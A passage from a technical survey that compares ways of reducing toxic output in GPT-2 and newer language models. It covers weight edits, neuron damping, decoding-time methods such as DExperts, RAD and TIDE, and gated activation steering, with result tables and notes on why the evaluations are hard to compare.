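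Methods that change the network in different ways can produce similarly low toxicity scores. In GPT-2 Medium, REPO lowered toxicity from 0.513 to 0.206, and DPO lowered it to 0.224. REPO's reduction held up better than DPO's when Sepahvand and colleagues tried to bring the toxic behaviour back. This is stronger evidence than a low score that REPO removed the ability to produce toxic text, but toxicity still rose in some of their tests on GPT-2 Medium, so the removal was incomplete.

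## Comparing the methods and their trade-offs

The table compares the main results for GPT-2. Each row gives the change from the unmodified model in the same study. The table also includes DPO for reference.

| Intervention | Version | Prompts | Scorer and summary | Toxicity | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 connections cut | Small | 4chan posts | Detoxify, mean score | −28% | Perplexity +1.6% |
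| 10 harmless value vectors promoted | Medium (probably) | Challenge subset | Perspective, share of toxic continuations | −47% | Perplexity +17% |
| Probe direction subtracted | Medium | Challenge subset | Perspective, mean score | −46% | Perplexity +8.6% |
| 55% of neurons changed by 1% | Medium | Challenge subset | Detoxify, mean score | −63% | Perplexity unchanged, F1 −5% |
| ProFS | Medium | Challenge subset | Detoxify, mean score | −44% | Perplexity +9.4% |
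| GloSS | Medium | Challenge subset | Detoxify, mean score | −57% | Perplexity +8.8% |
| Task arithmetic | Large | One mild opening | Detoxify, share of toxic texts | −83% | Perplexity +3.0% |
| AurA | XL | 5,000 at random | RoBERTa, toxicity probability | −24% | Perplexity −3.3% |
| DExperts | XL | 5,000 at random | RoBERTa, toxicity probability | −16% | Perplexity +5.1% |
| DPO | Medium | Challenge subset | Perspective, mean score | −54% | Perplexity +7.6% |

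The reductions in these rows can't be ranked directly because the tests differ. Task arithmetic shows the largest reduction, but it was measured with a mild opening, after which only 4.8% of the original model's texts were toxic. AurA's 24% is the drop in the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If all prompts were alike, the chance for a single continuation would have dropped by about 29%, about the same as for the 12 cuts.

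DPO reduced toxicity in GPT-2 Medium by 54% in one study and 61% in another, even though both used the same prompts and number of training pairs. A seven-point gap between two rows of the table could therefore come from differences in the classifier and the training run alone.

The side effects are also hard to compare, because the teams measured perplexity on at least four collections of text. Even the same collection can give different values. For example, unmodified GPT-2 Medium has a perplexity of 21.7 on WikiText-2 in Lee and colleagues' study and 29.7 in Uppaal and colleagues'. Each team also used its own rule to choose the strength of its edit. Comparisons within one set-up, such as AurA against DExperts or ProFS against GloSS, are more reliable.

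### DExperts and other decoding-time methods

Decoding-time methods leave the network alone and change the probabilities it produces for the next token. DExperts does this with its non-toxic and toxic helper models. If GPT-2 gives a token the probability p, and the helpers give it p⁺ (non-toxic) and p⁻ (toxic), the new probability is proportional to

p × (p⁺ / p⁻)^α

Suppose the toxic helper gives a swear word a probability of 10% and the non-toxic helper gives it 1%. With α = 1, DExperts multiplies GPT-2's probability for the word by 0.1 before normalisation. If both helpers give a word the same probability, the factor is 1.

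DExperts resembles subtracting a toxic direction after the last layer, since both penalise individual words. But the subtraction penalises a word by nearly the same amount in every sentence, while the DExperts penalty depends on the preceding text. In a sentence about household waste, for example, both of its helper models might assign "garbage" a high probability, in which case DExperts would not penalise it.

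DExperts has to run two extra helper models for every token, while AurA and the weight edits add no computation during generation. The helpers must also split text into the same tokens as the main model, so GPT-2 helpers don't work with a model that has a different vocabulary.

Suau and colleagues ran DExperts with its recommended settings on GPT-2 XL, using the same prompts and classifier as for AurA. They also used HONEST, a test that counts completions containing words from a list of hurtful terms.

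| Method | Toxicity, all prompts | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity, non-toxic prompts | HONEST | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.382 | 0.751 | 0.282 | 0.228 | 29.07 |
| Best detectors zeroed | 0.348 | 0.746 | 0.239 | 0.217 | 28.90 |
| DExperts | 0.321 | 0.697 | 0.222 | 0.204 | 30.55 |
| AurA | 0.289 | 0.679 | 0.183 | 0.184 | 28.11 |

AurA did better than DExperts on every measure. The methods rank in the same order on HONEST as on the RoBERTa classifier, which is reassuring because HONEST uses a word list instead of a trained classifier. However, the test covers only one setting of DExperts, and a larger α might have removed more toxicity but raised perplexity further.

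### A 2026 comparison on GPT-2 Large

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, compared seven methods on GPT-2 Large with the 1,199 challenge prompts. Four of them work at decoding time:

- DExperts, as described above.
- GeDi uses a smaller language model to estimate, for each candidate token, how likely the text would be to count as non-toxic.
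- RAD (reward-augmented decoding) has a small reward model score the candidates, and adds β times the reward to each one's score.
- SASA does something similar with a linear classifier of the main model's own internal activity.

Two others, DeStein and Toxification Reversal, steer the model's internal activity along directions found by contrasting toxic and non-toxic text. The seventh is the paper's own method, TIDE (test-time iterative detoxification via embeddings).

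TIDE changes the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens at the input. Let X be those vectors and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the model's continuation. TIDE adds random noise Uᵢ to X several times, generates and scores a continuation each time, and estimates the direction in which toxicity rises:

g = (1/N) Σ Uᵢ (Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ

It then moves X a fixed distance in the opposite direction and repeats. For example, suppose μ = 0.1, the current score is 0.8, and three noise vectors change it to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Their weights in the sum are −2, 0 and 1, so the step moves X towards the first vector and away from the third. TIDE stops once a continuation scores below 0.5, or after ten rounds. On GPT-2 Large it used eight noise vectors per round and needed 3.17 rounds on average, or about 29 scored continuations.

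The altered vectors still lie closest to the original tokens, so converting them back to text gives the original prompt. TIDE therefore needs a way to feed the model vectors instead of words, but it doesn't need access to the model's weights.

For the main comparison, Saglam and Kalogerias generated three 20-token continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1 and scored them with Perspective. Temperature divides the model's token scores before they are converted to probabilities, so at a low value the model nearly always picks the most likely token. Perplexity here is output perplexity, computed with GPT-2 XL, and can't be compared with the perplexities in the first table.

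| Method | Mean toxicity | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.460 | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.482 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 4.18 |
| SASA, β = 75 | 0.488 | 0.587 | 0.630 | 4.20 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.481 | 0.579 | 0.621 | 4.20 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.271 | 0.334 | 0.321 | 6.63 |
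| GeDi | 0.245 | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.157 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 75 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.066 | 6.25 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.102 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 7.21 |
| DeStein | 0.087 | 0.116 | 0.062 | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.122 | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.53 |

RAD at β = 50 beat GeDi and Toxification Reversal on every measure. DeStein had the lowest mean toxicity but more than doubled output perplexity. Some of that rise may only reflect more polite text.

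TIDE's near-zero toxicity probability results mostly from its stopping rule. It keeps running until Perspective scores a continuation below 0.5, and the toxicity probability counts continuations that Perspective scores above 0.5. The other methods don't use the scorer that evaluates them. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore rescored the same text with Detoxify, an independent scorer. On GPT-2 Large, at nearly equal perplexity, TIDE's expected maximum toxicity was 25% lower than RAD's under Perspective (0.156 against 0.209) but only 6% lower under Detoxify (0.114 against 0.121).

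A simpler method would generate about 29 continuations and use the same scorer to keep the least toxic one. The baselines don't include this, so it is unclear how much the search over input vectors adds. This method would need a higher temperature, because at 0.1 the continuations would be nearly identical.

Saglam and Kalogerias also argue that TIDE's steering direction is close to optimal if toxicity varies smoothly with X, though they acknowledge that they can't verify this. Smoothness seems doubtful at a temperature of 0.1, where a small change in X usually leaves the text unchanged but occasionally replaces a word, making the score jump. Averaging over noise smooths out these jumps, which may be why the method works anyway. TIDE is slower than RAD, averaging 4.4 seconds per prompt compared with 0.6.

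### How temperature changes the result

Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the weak results for SASA largely to the low temperature. DExperts may have the same problem. Suppose a swear word is twice as probable as the only alternative, and a method cuts this ratio to 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the swear word's probability falls from 67% to 60%. At 0.1, the ratios become 2¹⁰ and 1.5¹⁰, and the probability falls only from 99.9% to 98.3%.

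Part of the comparison was repeated at a temperature of 1, with 25 continuations per prompt. TIDE averaged several continuations for each score to handle the extra randomness.

| Method | GPT-2 Large: expected maximum toxicity | GPT-2 Large: output perplexity | Qwen3-4B: expected maximum toxicity | Qwen3-4B: output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 7.66 | 0.589 | 7.59 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.366 | 12.22 | 0.481 | 7.06 |
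| SASA, β = 100 | 0.448 | 13.57 | 0.558 | 6.90 |
| TIDE | 0.324 | 13.98 | 0.233 | 7.87 |

SASA went from having almost no effect on GPT-2 Large to halving its expected maximum toxicity. TIDE had the lowest toxicity in this test but also the highest perplexity, so neither TIDE nor RAD was better on both measures. SASA's change shows that even a comparison on one model with one set of prompts can depend on a decoding setting. DExperts shows the same sensitivity across studies. It cut mean toxicity by only 7% in the low-temperature test, but in Surana and colleagues' test on GPT-2 Small, every continuation scored below 0.5.

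Saglam and Kalogerias did not test editing weights, damping neurons or cutting connections, so none of this determines the order of the rows in the first table.

### Steering only when the context calls for it

Constant steering changes every token, including those in harmless text. Goyal and colleagues tried to avoid this in GPT-2 Small by steering only when a toxic feature was active. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, first released in December 2025, replaced the on-off switch with a gradual one. For simple subtraction, their method (DSAS) amounts to

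x ← x − h(x)αW, with h(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, and h(x) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the current stream vector comes from toxic text. This gate leaves the vector unchanged at h = 0 and applies the full subtraction at h = 1. Each layer has its own classifier, trained on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The gate also works with other kinds of steering, because it only sets how far to move from the original vector towards the steered one.

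A rough calculation shows why a gate should help. For small α, the damage from subtraction grows roughly with the square of α. If the gate opens fully on a quarter of the tokens in ordinary text and stays shut on the rest, average damage falls to a quarter of its ungated level. Doubling α then brings average damage back to that level, while toxic text gets twice the correction.

The measured curves show a trend in the same direction. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested three steering methods at varying strengths, with and without the gate, on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Gemma 2. At the original strength, the gate preserved ability but let toxicity rise slightly. At higher strengths, it gave lower perplexity and better scores on the MMLU multiple-choice exam for the same level of toxicity.

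They also report the lowest toxicity that each method reached without raising Wikipedia perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%. The prompts come from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, and a RoBERTa classifier scores the outputs. CAA adds the average difference between non-toxic and toxic activations, ITI uses a classifier's direction, and LinEAS learns a scale and a shift for each number in the activation vector.

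| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| ITI | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| CAST (on-off gate) | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

Adding the gate reduced the remaining toxicity in all nine cases, by 18% to 65%. Conditional steering isn't always better, though. CAST, an earlier method that applies either full steering or none, did much worse on Gemma 2 than CAA did without a gate. On the larger Qwen model, however, CAST beat two of the three DSAS combinations.

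A gate also concentrates the damage in the places where it opens. In the calculation above, doubling α quadruples the damage there, but perplexity on Wikipedia would barely rise. The toxic examples come from RealToxicityPrompts, whose labels come from Perspective, so the gate could open on dialect or on harmless mentions of minorities. Loss on those texts, and on ordinary text after a toxic passage, would be a better test of a gate than loss on Wikipedia.

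### Which tokens to steer

DSAS changes both how many tokens get steered and which ones. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects by having every method steer the same share of tokens, such as half, with the same vector and strength. One of their rules steers the tokens whose stream vectors are furthest from the desired behaviour. Another, CLABS, also keeps a running average of recent deviations, so it steers more when the text has been drifting for a while.

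They applied the toxicity vector to Gemma 2 while it answered ordinary instructions, and measured the perplexity of its answers.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0 |
| All | 41.2 |
| Half, chosen at random | 30.2 |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 |

Steering a random half of the tokens caused about half of the damage (0.27 nats instead of 0.58), in line with the rough calculation. Choosing the tokens with CLABS reduced the damage to 0.04 nats. Steering fewer tokens therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the total reduction, and the choice of tokens accounted for the rest. On toxic prompts, both selection rules also reduced toxicity more than random choice with the same budget, most clearly when the budget was small.

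### Choosing neurons as well

A gate that opens only at the right tokens still lets the whole vector through. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) add two more gates, which open or close separately for each number in the stream vector. They call these numbers neurons, but these are different from the MLP neurons in the earlier sections.

The first gate is fixed and keeps a number only if its AUROC for separating toxic from non-toxic examples is at least seven standard deviations from chance. With 700 examples of each kind, the AUROC must be below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. AurA's threshold of 0.5 is much looser.

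The second gate depends on the current text. For each number, Fereidouni and colleagues fit one normal distribution to its values on toxic examples and another to its values on non-toxic ones, and steer the number only if its current value is more likely under the toxic distribution. If a number averages 4 on toxic text and 2 on non-toxic text, with equal spread, the dividing line is 3, so they would steer it at 3.5 but not at 2.5.

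The gates were tested on Gemma 3 (4B) and Qwen3 (1.7B), again with settings chosen for the lowest toxicity within limits of 5% on perplexity and 3% on MMLU. The figures are the percentages of RealToxicityPrompts continuations that a RoBERTa classifier labelled toxic.

| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with fixed gate | 2.06% | 3.18% |
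| DSAS with text-dependent gate | 1.26% | 1.86% |
| DSAS with both (GAPS) | 0.48% | 2.32% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with both (GAPS) | 2.14% | 2.12% |

GAPS more than halved the toxicity that DSAS left in Gemma 3, but on Qwen3 the text-dependent gate did better alone. The setting that gave 0.48% lowered MMLU from 0.586 to 0.569, and the limit was about 0.568, so a slightly stricter limit would have ruled it out. The full curves are more reliable evidence. On both models, at each level of toxicity, GAPS had perplexity equal to or lower than that of the method it was added to. It also preserved MMLU better on Gemma 3, while on Qwen3 the methods were about equal over most of the range.

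The text-dependent gate also performed better than the rule from *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, which changes a value whenever it falls in the range typical of toxic text. That range often overlaps with the range for harmless text, so the older rule changes many values that need no correction.

### GPT-2 and the newer models

Several patterns from GPT-2 recur in these models. Stronger steering lowers toxicity but does more damage to the model, and ability drops sharply at the highest strengths. Knowing which parts of the network respond to toxic text isn't enough to choose a good edit. In seven of Fereidouni and colleagues' eight settings, checking whether a number currently looked toxic worked better than selecting numbers by AUROC alone. Selective steering also helped GPT-2 Small in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, although no GPT-2 results have been published for DSAS or GAPS.

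The order of the methods doesn't carry over reliably. At a temperature of 1, RAD lowered expected maximum toxicity by 60% in GPT-2 Large and by only 18% in Qwen3-4B. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, found similar reversals among newer models when they compared eight steering methods under one protocol. These are four of them, with the share of toxic continuations on 1,000 prompts:

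| Method | Gemma 2 (2B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Qwen 2.5 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16% | 5.14% | 3.26% |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50% | 0.72% | 3.64% |
| ITI | 0.96% | 0.64% | 0.96% |
| ActAdd | 1.10% | 0.56% | 0.16% |
| A-LQR | 0.18% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Mean-AcT, the shift that outperformed AurA in Gemma 2, had no benefit in Qwen 2.5. A-LQR, the paper's own method, measures how far the residual stream is from a target along the toxicity direction and uses a linear approximation of the later layers to plan the correction. It gave the lowest toxicity in all three models, but it raised output perplexity by 37% in Gemma 2, compared with 9% in Qwen 2.5.

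Benchmarks also detect damage better in newer models. ActAdd, which adds a fixed vector, lowered the MMLU scores of each of these three models by 18 or 19 points, whereas GPT-2 Small's benchmark scores barely changed even when its text was incoherent.

Subtracting a probe direction more than doubled Gemma 2's perplexity in Yang and colleagues' experiments, far more damage than steering did in GPT-2. This now looks like a consequence of their particular set-up rather than a general effect of steering newer models. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered the same model with CAA at the attention outputs and cut toxicity by three-quarters, with a 5% rise in perplexity and no gate. The prompts and classifiers differ, so the reductions in toxicity aren't comparable, but the choice of test text is unlikely to explain such a large difference in perplexity.

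Newer models can also be asked for polite text. In Suau and colleagues' tests on a version of Falcon-7B trained to follow instructions, adding an instruction cut toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average, and combining it with AurA raised the factor to 2.35. GPT-2 is unlikely to gain as much because it lacks this training.
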